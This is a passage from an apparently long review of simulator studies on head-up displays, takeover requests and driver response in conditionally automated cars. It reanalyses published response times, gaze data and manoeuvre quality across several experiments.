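The cars coming up from behind are a better test, because students who got generic requests had to check the cars' positions themselves. If the HUD had held their attention, they should have checked their mirrors less. The share of time spent on the mirrors did not differ significantly between displays (p = 0.30). Knowing how often students pulled out in front of a fast car with each display would settle the matter, but Shi and colleagues do not report this.

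The type of request affected mirror use much more. Students with generic requests spent 12.42% of the time looking at the mirrors, compared with 6.51% for those with informative requests. The green line in the informative requests showed which lane was free, and many students seem to have trusted it.

### A richer HUD and a 15-second countdown

*The Effects of Driving Disengagement on Response Time*, which Strle, Košir and colleagues presented at a Slovenian conference in 2022, reports a University of Ljubljana experiment with 28 drivers aged 21 to 57. Each drove a 13-kilometre route from a suburb into a city centre in a moving simulator, once with an ordinary instrument panel and once with a HUD as well. Each drive included four takeover requests, prompted by a busy crossing, a complicated junction or a simulated fault.

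The visual request appeared 15 seconds before the automation switched off, and on the HUD it included a countdown. A loud tone sounded 5 seconds before the switch-off, so drivers first had 10 seconds of silent warning. A car approved under UN Regulation 157 could show such a silent warning only as advance notice. Strle and colleagues timed responses from the visual request until the driver turned the wheel at least 6 degrees, pressed a pedal with at least 40 newtons, or pressed a button.

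Having the HUD made no significant difference to drivers' response time. The table gives the published averages. The number of takeovers behind each one, in brackets, is calculated from the reported standard deviations and standard errors.

| Drivers | Panel only | Panel and HUD | Difference with HUD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women over 25 | 7.78 s (25) | 6.99 s (28) | −0.78 s |
| Women 25 or under | 8.43 s (17) | 7.63 s (18) | −0.80 s |
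| Men over 25 | 10.06 s (24) | 9.65 s (26) | −0.41 s |
| Men 25 or under | 8.03 s (26) | 8.91 s (26) | +0.88 s |
| All | 8.56 s (92) | 8.32 s (98) | −0.24 s |

Three of the four groups were faster with the HUD. This is weak evidence that the HUD is better, because at least three groups would be faster with it about 31% of the time even if the two displays were equally good.

### Why this result says so little

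Response times ranged from 1.4 to 15.2 seconds, with an overall standard deviation of about 4.8 seconds. An even spread over that range would give a standard deviation of only 4.0 seconds, so the times were clustered towards the two ends. Some drivers took over within a few seconds of the visual message, while others waited for the tone or for the countdown to run out. Few takeovers may have happened near the average of about 8.4 seconds.

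With that much variation, the 95% interval for the HUD's effect on takeover time runs from 1.6 seconds faster to 1.1 seconds slower, assuming the takeovers are independent. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.9 seconds. Detecting a 0.14-second advantage would take about 18,000 takeovers with each display, compared with the 112 that Strle and colleagues planned.

The response time also measures something different here. A driver with 7 seconds before a crash acts as soon as possible, but one with 15 seconds and a visible countdown can see the message at once, finish a game on the phone and take over with 3 seconds left. A long response time therefore does not show that the driver noticed the message late. The HUD might even have encouraged drivers to wait, because its countdown showed exactly how much time they had left.

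Strle and colleagues do not report how many drivers responded before the tone, which would be a more useful figure. Drivers who took more than 10 seconds had either missed the silent message or ignored it, and if the HUD made the message easier to notice, fewer drivers should have needed the tone.

The table also accounts for only 190 of the 224 takeovers expected from 28 drivers with eight each. Twenty are missing from the panel-only drives and 14 from the HUD drives, and the paper does not explain why. Non-responses seem to have stayed in the data, because the longest time in all eight groups is between 15.1 and 15.2 seconds, just after the automation switched off, and the researchers had a code for drivers who did not react. Those drivers would have counted as taking about 15 seconds, which is as arbitrary as the 7 seconds that Gomaa and colleagues assigned to a miss.

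The driver's activity affected takeover time more than the display did. Drivers busy with a task responded later than resting drivers, and when one takeover of each kind is picked at random, the busy driver is slower 70% of the time. Among busy drivers, men took 10.9 seconds on average and women 8.6. Ceglar, in *Observing Driver's Cognitive Load in a Driving Simulator*, describes what appears to be the same experiment and says that drivers were free to use a phone, read a magazine or relax. A driver who read during one drive and rested during the other would add a difference unrelated to the display. Half the drivers started with the HUD and half without, which balances practice effects but not differences in activity between drives.

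Strle and colleagues also trained a machine-learning model to predict response times. The model relied less on display type than on any other variable, including sex, which also has only two values. This agrees with the other results but adds little evidence, because they trained the model on the same 190 takeovers.

### Position and content together

Even a much larger experiment of this kind could not show what the position of a display does, because the HUD differed from the panel in what it displayed as well as where. Stojmenova Pečečnik and Sodnik, in *Increasing Driver’s Situational Awareness in Semi-automated Vehicles Using a Head-up Display*, describe the design in more detail, again for what seems to be the same experiment. The HUD displayed:

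- speed, the speed limit and a warning when the driver exceeded it
- which assistance systems were available or active, and whether the car was driving itself
- a warning when the car ahead was too close
- important road signs, 150 metres in advance
- directions drawn on the lane itself
- short text messages

During a takeover request, the HUD still showed the speed, the speed limit and the automation status, and added the countdown and boxes around potentially relevant road users. The panel remained underneath, so drivers with the HUD had two displays to look at.

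The lack of a difference could therefore come from several effects that cancel out. The boxes might help drivers find a pedestrian, while the rest of the image might clutter the view and the countdown might lead them to wait. Isolating the effect of position would require showing the same message in both places, as Shi and colleagues did.

An earlier experiment by the Ljubljana group shows that a HUD's content can matter. Thirty drivers each used four HUDs, either flat or augmented reality, with less or more information. According to Stojmenova Pečečnik and Sodnik, drivers reacted fastest with the flat HUD that showed more information, and looked away from the road least with the augmented-reality HUD that showed more information. They give no figures. Because all four displays were head-up, position cannot explain the differences between them.

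Stojmenova Pečečnik and Sodnik also report preliminary driving results from the later experiment. Drivers did better overall with the HUD, mostly because they kept to the speed limits, especially in 30 km/h zones. This is a benefit, but it has more to do with seeing the speed limit and a speeding warning than with takeovers. The route included five stretches of manual driving, and the results do not separate the seconds after a takeover from the rest.

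### How long the steering takes to settle

Neither experiment followed the driving for long after the takeover. Shi and colleagues stopped measuring when the car passed the broken-down vehicle, and Strle and colleagues measured only response time. In *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024) used data from the two Ljubljana experiments to study driving after the takeover.

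The analysis combined 704 takeovers, 480 from the comparison of four HUDs and 224 from the comparison of the HUD and the panel. It covered steering activity, speed, gaze and several physiological signals in windows that began every 2 seconds, from the moment the driver took over up to 12 seconds later. A measure counted as settled from the first window that did not differ significantly from any later one.

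| Measure | Settled after |
|---|---|
| Braking; time looking away from the road | about 2 s |
| Pupil size, a sign of mental load | about 6 s |
| Steering activity | about 8 s |
| Speed | 8 to 10 s |
| Heart rate | 10 s or more |
| Skin conductance, a sign of arousal | not within the time measured |

A settling time of 8 seconds is longer than the time budget in Shi and colleagues' experiment. A driver who took over after 2.7 seconds and needed another 8 to settle would still be unsteady almost 4 seconds after reaching the hazard. Gruden and colleagues suggest that the time budget should cover both the response and the settling, which would mean more than 10 seconds.

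That is probably too strict as a general rule. The drivers were dealing with pedestrian crossings, a five-lane junction, a school zone and a parking space, so the route itself required some of the steering after each takeover. The definition also depends on the amount of data. With 704 takeovers, even a small difference between two windows is statistically significant, but in a smaller study the same drivers would seem to settle sooner. Drivers take even longer to feel in control. In a study by Kim and colleagues that Gruden and colleagues cite, drivers asked to say "stable" when they felt ready did so after 11.5 to 28.7 seconds on average.

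Gruden and colleagues pooled the data from both experiments rather than comparing displays, because they wanted a result that holds for any kind of takeover request. But 592 of the 704 takeovers (84%) had a HUD, made up of all 480 from the earlier experiment and half of the 224 from the later one. The 8-second figure therefore mostly describes drivers using a HUD, and there is no matching figure for drivers using the panel.

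They also describe the requests differently from Strle and colleagues, saying that the visual message and the tone came together 5 seconds before the automation switched off, with an earlier countdown in a few cases. This fits the earlier experiment, but the later one had response times of up to 15.2 seconds, which only make sense with the 15-second countdown that both Strle and colleagues and Stojmenova Pečečnik and Sodnik describe. The pooled drivers therefore had very different amounts of time to prepare, which could easily affect how quickly they settled.

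A follow-up by Gruden and Jakus (2024), *Razlike med posameznimi vozniki pri stabilizaciji po prevzemu vodenja pogojno avtomatiziranega vozila*, compared the same 58 drivers with one another and, like the earlier study, did not compare displays. Drivers aged 30 to 50 slowed down the most after taking over and then sped up again, while the youngest drivers slowed down and stayed slow. In the first 2 seconds, drivers who had used a simulator many times braked an average of 0.42 m/s² harder than those who had never used one.

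Every driver in the later experiment drove both with and without the HUD, so its 224 takeovers would allow a direct comparison of how soon steering settles after a takeover. Neither paper makes that comparison, so it is still unknown whether steering settles sooner with a HUD.

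## Where the driver is looking when the request arrives

The students tested by Shi and colleagues were looking down at a phone when the request came, and they took over equally fast with a HUD and an instrument panel. Gomaa and colleagues suggest that a HUD may help only drivers whose eyes are already near it, since drivers absorbed in a phone may not respond to its warning. In their data, only one of two gaze groups did better with the HUD, but the paper is inconsistent about where that group was looking.

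For the illustrative car, these are the angles between the driver's gaze and each place where a request could appear:

| Driver is looking at | Request on HUD | Request on instrument panel | Request on console screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The road straight ahead | 6° | 18° | 35° |
| A film on the HUD | 0° | 13° | 31° |
| A film on the console screen | 31° | 25° | 0° |
| A phone 50° below straight ahead | 44° | 32° | 33° |

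The HUD is the nearest display for a driver in the first two rows and the farthest for a driver in the other two.

Where the request appears and where the driver's other task appears are separate design choices, although people call both "using a HUD." A carmaker can show the request on a HUD while the driver types on a phone, or show the driver's film on a HUD and put the request somewhere else. Most of the experiments below changed where the task was displayed and kept the request in the same place. They can show whether it helps to have the driver's eyes up when a request arrives, but not whether the request itself works better on a HUD.

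### Reading sentences on the windscreen

In *Displays for Productive Non-Driving Related Tasks*, Schartmüller, Weigl and colleagues (2021) had 53 people judge whether sentences made sense while a simulated car drove itself at 120 km/h. In one drive the sentences appeared on a half-transparent white HUD panel over the sky in the upper windscreen, and in the other a synthetic voice read them out. The drivers answered with a mouse on the centre console in both drives, so their hands were equally busy.

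Four times in each drive, two of the three vehicles ahead stopped, and the driver had 5 seconds to steer into the one free lane. Each takeover request was a beep and the words "Please Take-Over", always shown on a tablet in the centre of the dashboard.

| Measure | Sentences on the HUD | Sentences read aloud |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the road after the request | 0.24 s | 0.11 s |
| First steering or pedal input | 2.50 s | 2.64 s |
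| Share of glances away from the road that lasted over 2 s | about 58% | about 18% |
| Change in pupil diameter, a sign of mental load | 0.47 mm | 0.25 mm |

All four differences were significant. Measures of how well people drove after taking over did not differ significantly, and every driver completed every manoeuvre.

People need about 0.2 seconds to move their eyes in response to a signal, so the listeners' average of 0.11 seconds means that many of them were already looking at the road when the beep sounded. They still acted 0.14 seconds later than the readers. Schartmüller and colleagues suspect that the readers' quicker action was a stress reaction. Another explanation is that the HUD panel vanished at the moment of the request, which gave the readers a large visual signal where they were looking.

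The 0.14-second difference is uncertain. The published effect size implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.26 seconds. The difference was not significant among the first 32 participants, whose results the researchers had already published, but became significant after they recruited 21 more. Adding participants after looking at the results makes a chance finding more likely.

The finding that driving quality did not suffer is also weaker than it sounds. The eye tracker could not follow glances to the mirrors, so the researchers removed any traffic that might overtake. Drivers who had been reading could therefore pull out without checking behind and not risk hitting an overtaking vehicle, even though their long glances away from the road suggest that they were still working out what was around them.

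### A film on a phone or on a HUD

A phone is a more natural comparison for a HUD than a voice is. In *Markov Chain Analysis of Gaze Transitions*, Pardo, Gonçalves and Li (2024) analysed the gaze of 46 drivers who each made three automated drives of about 13 minutes. The drivers watched a TV show on a handheld phone in one drive and on a HUD in another, and had no task in the third. The see-through HUD image was 76 cm wide, appeared 3.75 metres from the driver's eyes and covered part of the road scene.

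Earlier analyses had mostly added up how long drivers looked at each thing. Pardo and colleagues wanted to know the order as well, so they used a Markov chain, which is a table of the probabilities of moving from each gaze target to each other one. They built it in steps:

1. They divided the driver's surroundings into ten areas: the centre, left and right screens showing the road, three mirrors, the navigation display, the centre console, the instrument panel, and "unknown" for everywhere else.
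2. They counted a fixation whenever the gaze stayed within a 1-degree radius for at least 150 milliseconds, and noted its area.
3. For each area, they worked out what share of the moves away from it went to each other area.

Suppose a driver's fixations run centre, phone, centre, mirror, centre, phone, centre, phone, centre, left screen, centre. The driver leaves the centre five times, three times for the phone and once each for the mirror and the left screen, so the "centre" row of the table is 60% phone, 20% mirror and 20% left screen. The "phone" row is 100% centre. The method assumes that the next target depends only on the current one, so it doesn't account for whether the driver checked the mirror a moment ago.

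| Measure | No task | Film on HUD | Film on phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-and-down spread of gaze | 6.1° | 3.9° | 10.9° |
| Side-to-side spread of gaze | 18.6° | 9.6° | 15.1° |
| Moves from the centre screen that went to "unknown" | 28% | 47% | 66% |
| Moves from the navigation display that went to the centre screen | 70% | 54% | 38% |

Phone users looked down a lot. About 71% of them held the phone near the steering wheel and 28% in their lap, and both places fell into the "unknown" gaze area. Drivers using the HUD kept their eyes up, but their side-to-side gaze spread was about half that of drivers with no task. The shares of their gaze shifts that went from the centre screen to the left screen (9% against 16%) and to the right screen (10% against 19%) were also about half as large. Pardo and colleagues conclude that a HUD is better than a phone but still makes drivers less likely to check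 places where a hazard could appear.

The film on the HUD lay inside the centre screen, so a driver watching it was counted as looking at the centre of the road. Drivers using the HUD returned to the centre about as often as drivers with no task, but they may only have been returning to the film. The percentages in each row also add up to 100, so when the share for the side screens and mirrors falls, the share for other places must rise. The combined share for the two side screens and two side mirrors was about 21 points lower in the HUD drives than in the no-task drives, and the share for "unknown" was about 20 points higher. That increase is therefore not evidence that drivers with the HUD looked away from the road more often.

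The gaze data stop when the request arrives. *Effects of different non-driving-related-task display modes* (Li, Schroeter and colleagues, 2020) covers the moments afterwards, in what seems to be the same experiment. The request drew drivers' eyes back to the driving scene in every condition. But when drivers had been watching the film on the phone, the task still affected their pupil size and glance duration after the film stopped. Li and colleagues judged the HUD better for keeping attention on the road. Glance duration is the more reliable of the two measures, because pupils also respond to light and a phone differs in brightness from a projected road scene.

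CARRS-Q's *Automated Vehicles* (2020), a one-page summary from the Queensland University of Technology road safety centre where the work took place, adds that drivers interrupted a film more often when it played on a HUD than on a phone, and switched between film and road with less effort. Pardo and colleagues also cite earlier findings from this set-up that drivers reacted faster to the request after using the HUD. The reaction was artificial, because the drive was a recording and the drivers could only move the wheel and pedals along with it. They could not steer badly or hit anything, so the experiment provides no evidence on takeover quality.

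### Hands or eyes

A driver watching a film on a phone has to put the phone down to take over, so any advantage of the HUD over the phone could come from having free hands as easily as from looking up.

Shi and Bengler (2022) help to separate the two in *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities' Characteristics on Takeover Performance*, which pools Level 3 experiments that compared takeover times after different activities. Their measure, Cohen's d, is nearly the same as the Hedges' g described earlier. The last column converts it into time, using the 0.7-second standard deviation assumed in earlier sections.

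| Comparison | Studies | Effect (d) | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active task against just monitoring | 12 | 0.66 | 0.46 s |
| Task the driver must put away against one that leaves the hands free | 11 | 0.63 | 0.44 s |
| Visual task against non-visual task | 9 | 0.33 | 0.23 s |

All three effects were significant. Occupied hands delayed drivers about twice as much as occupied eyes. The meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues also found a much longer delay with a handheld device than with a visual task, though the two reviews probably share many experiments.

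Shi and Bengler explain the effect of a visual task with a theory of task switching. To change tasks, a person has to adopt the new goal and recall its rules, then recognise what is going on, choose a response and make a movement. A driver listening to music can watch the traffic and do some of this before the request comes, whereas a driver playing Tetris has to start from the beginning. Occupied hands simply add a physical delay. Shi and Bengler suggest that carmakers make handheld devices unnecessary or give drivers somewhere to put things down quickly.

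Watching a film on a HUD would leave the driver's hands free, but so would watching it on a fixed console screen. It would still be a visual task, even with the road behind the image. A fair test of whether looking up helps would therefore compare the same film on a HUD and on a fixed head-down screen. Neither the Queensland researchers nor Schartmüller and colleagues made that comparison.

### Getting the eyes off the film

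If a film on a HUD holds the driver's gaze, a warning beside the film might be enough to draw their eyes away. Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024) tested this in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* with 215 people, who watched one-minute documentaries on a simulated HUD during a 14-minute recorded drive.

The researchers had 18 experts rate how difficult each moment of the drive was, and used the ratings as a stand-in for the car's uncertainty. They divided the drivers into four groups. One group saw only the film. Another also saw bars beside the film that grew and turned from green to red as uncertainty rose. For a third, the message "check environment" replaced the picture whenever uncertainty passed a threshold, while the sound continued. The last group had both the bars and the interruptions.

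| Group | Time looking at the film area, whole drive | Same, excluding high-uncertainty periods |
|---|---|---|
| Film only | 473 s | 430 s |
| Film and bars | 512 s | 465 s |
| Film and interruptions | 376 s | 352 s |
| Film, bars and interruptions | 355 s | 332 s |

With the film alone, drivers looked at it for more than half the drive. Drivers who had the bars looked at the film slightly longer, though not significantly so, and in the gaze recordings they seemed slow to notice a pedestrian about to step into the road. Interruptions significantly reduced the time drivers spent looking at the film. About four-fifths of that reduction came in the second column, when the film was playing for every group, so the film's absence does not fully explain it. The interrupted drivers kept checking the road at intervals after the film came back, which Gerber and colleagues call echoes.

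These results suggest that placing a visual signal close to the driver's gaze is not enough. The bars were right next to what the drivers were watching, much closer than an instrument panel would be to someone watching the road. The interruption worked because it removed the picture. UN Regulation 157 already requires approved cars to stop showing films on their own screens when a takeover request begins, and Schartmüller and colleagues did the same with their HUD.

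It is unclear whether the extra looking made drivers readier to take over. They also had to press a button whenever they saw a special roadside sign, and the groups did not differ significantly in how many signs they noticed (p = 0.155). The paper gives identical statistics for how quickly they pressed, which is probably a copying error. No driver took over the car. The film appeared at the same distance as the road, so a driver looking through it at the traffic counted as watching the film.

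### Moving the request to the driver's gaze

The opposite approach is to keep the task where it is and show the request there. In a simulator experiment, 52 people did a number-memory task low on the centre of a stereoscopic dashboard, whose images appear to have depth when the driver wears special glasses. Their car was following a truck, which stopped. Five seconds before the car would have hit it, a tone sounded and a takeover request appeared. One of the two neighbouring lanes contained another vehicle, hidden behind the truck.

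Each driver saw requests in one of four forms:

- a plain warning icon in the instrument cluster behind the wheel
- a small picture of the traffic, including the hidden vehicle, in the instrument cluster
- the same picture at the spot where the driver was doing the memory task
- a larger version of the picture high on the centre of the dashboard

Drivers took 1.75 seconds to react on average, and the form of the request made no significant difference to reaction time. It did affect which lane they chose. Drivers who saw the picture in the cluster or at the task location made significantly more safe takeovers than those who saw the icon, but drivers who saw the large picture did not. Stereoscopic depth helped a little. Each driver had 4 takeovers with flat images and 4 with stereoscopic ones, and on average got 2.73 right with the flat images and 2.98 with the stereoscopic ones. Choosing a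 lane at random would give about 2 right out of 4.

In the gaze recordings, drivers with the picture in the instrument cluster glanced back and forth between it and the road, and first looked at the road later than those with the icon. Drivers with the picture at the task location took one long look at it, then turned to the road and rarely checked the mirror.

The experiment gives clearer evidence about the content of the request than about its best position. The picture was better than the icon when shown in the cluster or at the driver's point of gaze, but the icon contained less information, and the researchers report no significant difference in safe takeovers between the picture's three positions. A review of takeover interfaces likewise found that showing the request on the device the driver is using does not affect takeover time. With only 13 drivers per form, however, the experiment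 could have missed a difference in reaction time of about 0.3 seconds. It also did not include a HUD, so it does not show how a request in the forward view would compare.

### What raised eyes are worth

Looking at a HUD rather than down when the request arrives probably saves a little time at best. A HUD task cannot free the eyes more than a spoken task does, so the estimated 0.23-second difference between visual and non-visual tasks is a rough ceiling on the time it could save over a head-down task. In practice, it may save no time at all. In the experiment by Schartmüller and colleagues, the listeners looked at the road first but acted last. Drivers with a traffic picture in the instrument cluster looked at the road later than those with an icon, but that small experiment did not show that they reacted more slowly. In both cases, reaction time seems to have depended on something other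 than the first look at the road, such as deciding what to do or getting back to the wheel.

A task on the HUD also has its own drawback, as drivers check the sides less often before the request and take longer glances away from the road after it. So far, nobody has shown that this leads to worse driving, but the takeovers that could have shown it had no overtaking traffic, and the drivers in the Queensland simulator could not steer the car.

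The best position for the request itself depends on the driver's task. If the driver is watching a film on the HUD, the car can replace the film with the request and the driver's eyes need not move, whereas the instrument panel is 13 degrees away. If the film is on the console screen, the same reasoning favours the console, at least for getting the driver's attention. If the driver is looking at a phone, the car usually cannot show the request there, and the HUD is the display farthest from the driver's gaze, so the request depends on its chime.

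## Head-up displays that also tell the driver what to do

A takeover request with no further information can bring the driver's eyes back to the road, but the driver still has to find the hazard and choose between braking and changing lane. A HUD can help by marking the hazard, colouring the free lane or pointing an arrow into it. In simulators, drivers usually handle the takeover better with these graphics. But most of the experiments change two things at once, because drivers with the HUD see the message in their forward view and also get information that the comparison group doesn't.

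Separating the effect of display position from the effect of the information shown requires testing generic and informative requests, each both head-up and head-down. Shi and colleagues tested all four combinations. Drivers made gentler manoeuvres after informative requests, but moving the icon from the panel to the HUD made no measurable difference. The other experiments each lack at least one combination, so their gains are hard to interpret without knowing the baseline.

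### Graphics drawn over the road

Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues (2019) tested 25 drivers, with an average age of 26, in a simulator experiment reported in *Rolling Out the Red (and Green) Carpet*. The car drove itself at 110 km/h in the right lane of a two-lane motorway while the driver played Angry Birds on a tablet in the centre console. It came up behind a vehicle doing 58 km/h and issued a takeover request 12 seconds before a collision would have occurred. A group of cars was then approaching from behind in the left lane at 150 km/h. The driver had time to pull out ahead of the group if it was 165 metres back, but had to brake and let it pass if it was 50 metres back.

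The seat vibrated with every request. In one drive that was the whole request, and in the other three a graphic appeared over the road at the same time:

- a blue sphere around the slow vehicle
- a "carpet", which was a green strip on the left lane when it was free and a red barrier along the lane markings when it was not
- an arrow, green and pointing left for a lane change, or red and pointing backwards for braking

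The graphics correspond to stages in Parasuraman and colleagues' scheme for describing automation. The sphere helps the driver find information, the carpet reduces the analysis the driver has to do, and the arrow removes the need to choose an action.

Each driver took over six times per drive, three times with the left lane free and three times with it blocked. These are the results for the free lane, with median times counted from the request:

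| Measure | Vibration only | With sphere | With carpet | With arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First look at the windscreen | 1.42 s | 1.59 s | 1.47 s | 1.43 s |
| First steering movement | 2.01 s | 2.34 s | 2.06 s | 2.13 s |
| Car crosses into the left lane | 6.97 s | 6.65 s | 5.54 s* | 5.54 s* |
| Takeovers in which the driver braked | 12% | 33% | 3% | 7% |

\* Significantly different from vibration only.

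The graphics made no significant difference to how soon drivers started to steer, but with the carpet or the arrow, the car was in the next lane 1.4 seconds sooner. The car was closing on the slow vehicle at 14.4 metres a second, so drivers who held their speed pulled out about 6.5 seconds before they would have reached it, instead of 5.0.

The sphere is the most helpful condition for separating the effect of a graphic's position from the effect of its content. It appeared in the forward view, as the carpet and the arrow did, but drivers did no better with it than with the vibration alone. They braked in a third of the takeovers where they could have changed lane. Eriksson and colleagues suspect that drivers didn't know what the sphere meant or took it as a sign of danger. Placing a graphic in the forward view was not enough to help, and the difference between the graphics seems to have come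 from their content.

The order of events may partly explain the sphere's poor results. In the other three drives, free and blocked lanes alternated, so a driver who noticed the pattern could guess what came next. In the sphere drive, the order was free, blocked, blocked, free, free, blocked. The vibration-only and arrow drives had the same order as each other, so the 1.4-second gap between them is the most trustworthy result in the experiment.

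The evidence that graphics prevent dangerous decisions is weaker. With the left lane blocked, drivers correctly waited for the other cars in 77% of takeovers with vibration only, 79% with the sphere, 85% with the carpet and 84% with the arrow. Eriksson and colleagues call this an improvement but give no significance test. The percentages fit 58 of 75 takeovers with vibration only and 64 of 75 with the carpet. If the takeovers were independent, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a fifth of the time. In the remaining 11 takeovers with the carpet, drivers pulled out across a red barrier in front of faster cars.

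The baseline in this experiment had no visual request, so the results cannot show whether the same carpet would have worked as well if drawn as a small picture on the instrument panel.

### Why the manoeuvre improves and the first response does not

Eriksson and colleagues expected this pattern because they regard reaching for the wheel as close to automatic. In their view, a driver who feels the seat vibrate grabs the wheel without deliberating, so the graphic doesn't help at that point.

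Drivers first looked at the windscreen about 1.5 seconds after the request and first moved the wheel at a little over 2 seconds. The graphic therefore had roughly half a second to influence that first movement, and then more than three seconds to influence the lane change.

The result also depends on how researchers measure the response. Eriksson and colleagues recorded the first steering movement that the sensors could distinguish from noise, which a driver can produce just by taking hold of the wheel. With a stricter threshold, such as the 10 degrees that some laboratories use, the takeover time would include more of the driver's decision, and the same graphic could appear to make takeovers faster.

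Kim, van Egmond and Happee (2021) found the same pattern in *Effects of User Interfaces on Take-Over Performance*, a review of 25 simulator studies. Four of the studies tested augmented reality, including the one by Eriksson and colleagues. Augmented reality did not significantly change the time of the first steering or braking input in any of the four, but it improved the driving afterwards in all of them. The review is slightly inconsistent, because its overall tally includes a case in which adding augmented reality to a touch signal significantly slowed drivers down. Only the experiment by Eriksson and colleagues fits that description, and its first reactions did not differ significantly.

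The same review links short takeover times most consistently to urgent sounds. In a 2015 study by Politis and colleagues, more urgent wording and vibration brought faster responses, but drivers sometimes failed to take back control, and they strayed further in their lane after taking over. In a 2018 study by Roche and Brandenburg, drivers responded faster to a more urgent request when they had 7 seconds to take over, but not significantly faster when they had 3, presumably because the situation on the road already looked urgent enough.

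Extra information can also slow the first response. Kim and colleagues list two studies in which drivers took significantly longer to respond when a visual signal accompanied the sound: 4.61 seconds instead of 3.24 in one, and 4.88 instead of 4.32 in the other. In the second study, the visual signal was a symbol of holding the steering wheel, and the experimenters attributed the delay to the time drivers needed to process it. A slower response is not always worse, since drivers may use some of that time to understand the situation, but an extra 1.4 seconds of reading is hard to justify when the hazard is 7 seconds away.

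### What counts as a better manoeuvre

Researchers disagree about what counts as good driving after a takeover, so the apparent benefit of guidance depends on the criteria used. Kim and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues with 46 drivers. Some saw an augmented-reality display with a red corridor over the dangerous part of the road, others saw one with a green path around the obstacle, and the rest saw neither. About 80% of the drivers without augmented reality only steered, whereas about half of those with it both steered and braked. Kim and colleagues take the extra braking as a sign of a safer takeover. Eriksson and colleagues consider braking unnecessary when the next lane is free, so they would have counted some of it as a fault.

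Both views are defensible because braking gives the driver time to check the next lane but endangers the car behind. An experiment without a following car leaves out that danger.

The colours in that experiment mattered too. A quarter of the drivers with the red corridor braked without changing lane, and nobody with the green path did so. If the 46 drivers were split evenly into three groups, that quarter would be about four people. Drivers with the green path also followed similar tracks around the obstacle, which suggests they treated the path as an instruction.

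Drivers who follow a displayed instruction may check their surroundings less. None of the drivers with the red corridor checked the lane beside them while changing lane. In the experiment by Eriksson and colleagues, when the left lane was blocked, drivers with the arrow faced straighter ahead about 2.3 seconds after the request than drivers with vibration only. Perhaps they already knew from the arrow what a look to the side would have shown them, or perhaps they were staring at it, which would be attention tunnelling. The head-movement data fit either explanation. In the study by Shi and colleagues, students likewise spent about half as much time looking at the mirrors when a line showed which lane was free.

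None of this did harm in these experiments, because the graphics were always right. Eriksson and colleagues say that future experiments should test guidance that is wrong or fails to appear. The obvious case is a display that marks a lane green when the system has failed to detect a motorcycle in it. This would be more dangerous than a generic request, because a driver who has only been told to take over still has a reason to look.

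### An experiment in which drivers did respond faster

A Virginia Tech study is the main evidence that guidance on a HUD can shorten a driver's first response. In *Guiding Driver Responses During Manual Takeovers from Automated Vehicles* (2023), Greatbatch, Dunn and colleagues tested 21 people aged 22 to 44. The participants wore a virtual-reality headset and rode in a simulated car that drove itself at 55 mph. They counted the letter "a" on a centre-console screen until the takeover request came, 5 seconds before the car would have hit traffic cones, a box or a stopped vehicle. Cars to the side and behind made some escape routes unsafe.

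The visual part of the request was a head-down icon, a HUD with a small bird's-eye picture of which lanes were free, or a HUD that coloured the lanes themselves green or red. Every request came with a tone, and in some drives a voice then said "Takeover Required" or told the driver which way to turn.

| Measure | Head-down icon | HUD, bird's-eye picture | HUD, coloured lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response | 2.03 s | 1.74 s* | 1.60 s* |
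| Smallest time to collision | 2.06 s | 2.33 s* | 2.51 s* |
| Awareness score | 78.7% | 81.2% | 82.9% |
| Preference, 0 to 10 (median) | 4 | 7* | 10* |

\* Greatbatch and colleagues report a significant difference from the head-down icon (p = 0.05 for the 2.33 s).

The baseline was a head-down request that contained less information than the HUDs, because only the HUDs showed which lanes were free. The location of the head-down request is also unclear. Greatbatch and colleagues show a takeover icon on the centre-console screen, but elsewhere describe the head-down display as a letter A between the speedometer and the tachometer that turned red when the automation was off.

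The HUD's position probably doesn't explain a gain of 0.3 to 0.4 seconds. These drivers were looking at the console screen, which in the illustrative car is farther from the HUD than from the instrument panel. With either display, the tone prompted them to look up. The shorter eye movement from a HUD to the road should save only about a tenth of a second.

The type of sound made no significant difference to response time (p = 0.78), which is hard to explain by content alone. If drivers only needed to know which way to go, hearing "Turn Left" should have helped them too. The words came after the tone and took time to say, so drivers may already have worked out which way to go by looking. Drivers may also use a direction more readily when they see it on the road than when they hear it. That would be an advantage of the HUD, but only when it has guidance to show.

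The two HUDs differed by only 0.14 seconds, which was not significant. Aligning the graphics with the road therefore had little detectable benefit over showing a simple picture in this experiment.

Greatbatch and colleagues probably found a faster first response because their drivers kept both hands on the wheel. These drivers did not have to put anything down or reach for the controls, so choosing a direction took up more of their response time, and guidance can shorten that choice. Level 3 drivers may take their hands off the wheel, and the advantage might shrink or disappear if they were holding something, such as a phone.

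The longer time to collision is not separate evidence of better driving, because anyone who reacts sooner will score higher on this measure. The screen went black as soon as the driver reacted, and the researchers took the smallest value before the driver braked or changed lane. The increases in time to collision, 0.27 and 0.45 seconds, are almost the same as the reductions in response time, 0.29 and 0.42 seconds. The experiment provides little evidence of how smoothly people drove once they had control.

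After each drive, participants answered questions about their lane, the objects around them, the signals they had received and what would happen next. The awareness scores in the table are based on these answers and did not differ significantly (p = 0.13). Greatbatch and colleagues point out that the other cars started from the same places every time, so participants could have learnt where to expect them. That makes the questions a poor test of whether a display improves awareness, and the scores are better treated as inconclusive than as evidence of no effect.

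Drivers chose the correct action in 84.4% of drives, and the type of display did not significantly affect this either. The intervals around the estimates are too wide to be informative, with one running from slightly lower odds of a correct action to 74 times higher. The pandemic cut data collection short in March 2020, and Greatbatch and colleagues dropped all the drives with forces on the steering wheel, which left nine conditions per person. The main analyses included only 19 drivers because two people had missing data.

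### A better HUD against a plainer one

*Augmented reality versus classical HUD to take over from automated driving* (Langlois and Soualmi, 2016) compared two HUDs, which kept the display position constant, so any gain had to come from the graphics. The 26 drivers had 10 seconds to take over and then had to change lane to follow the navigation, with traffic slowing in the lane they were joining. The study had no head-down condition.

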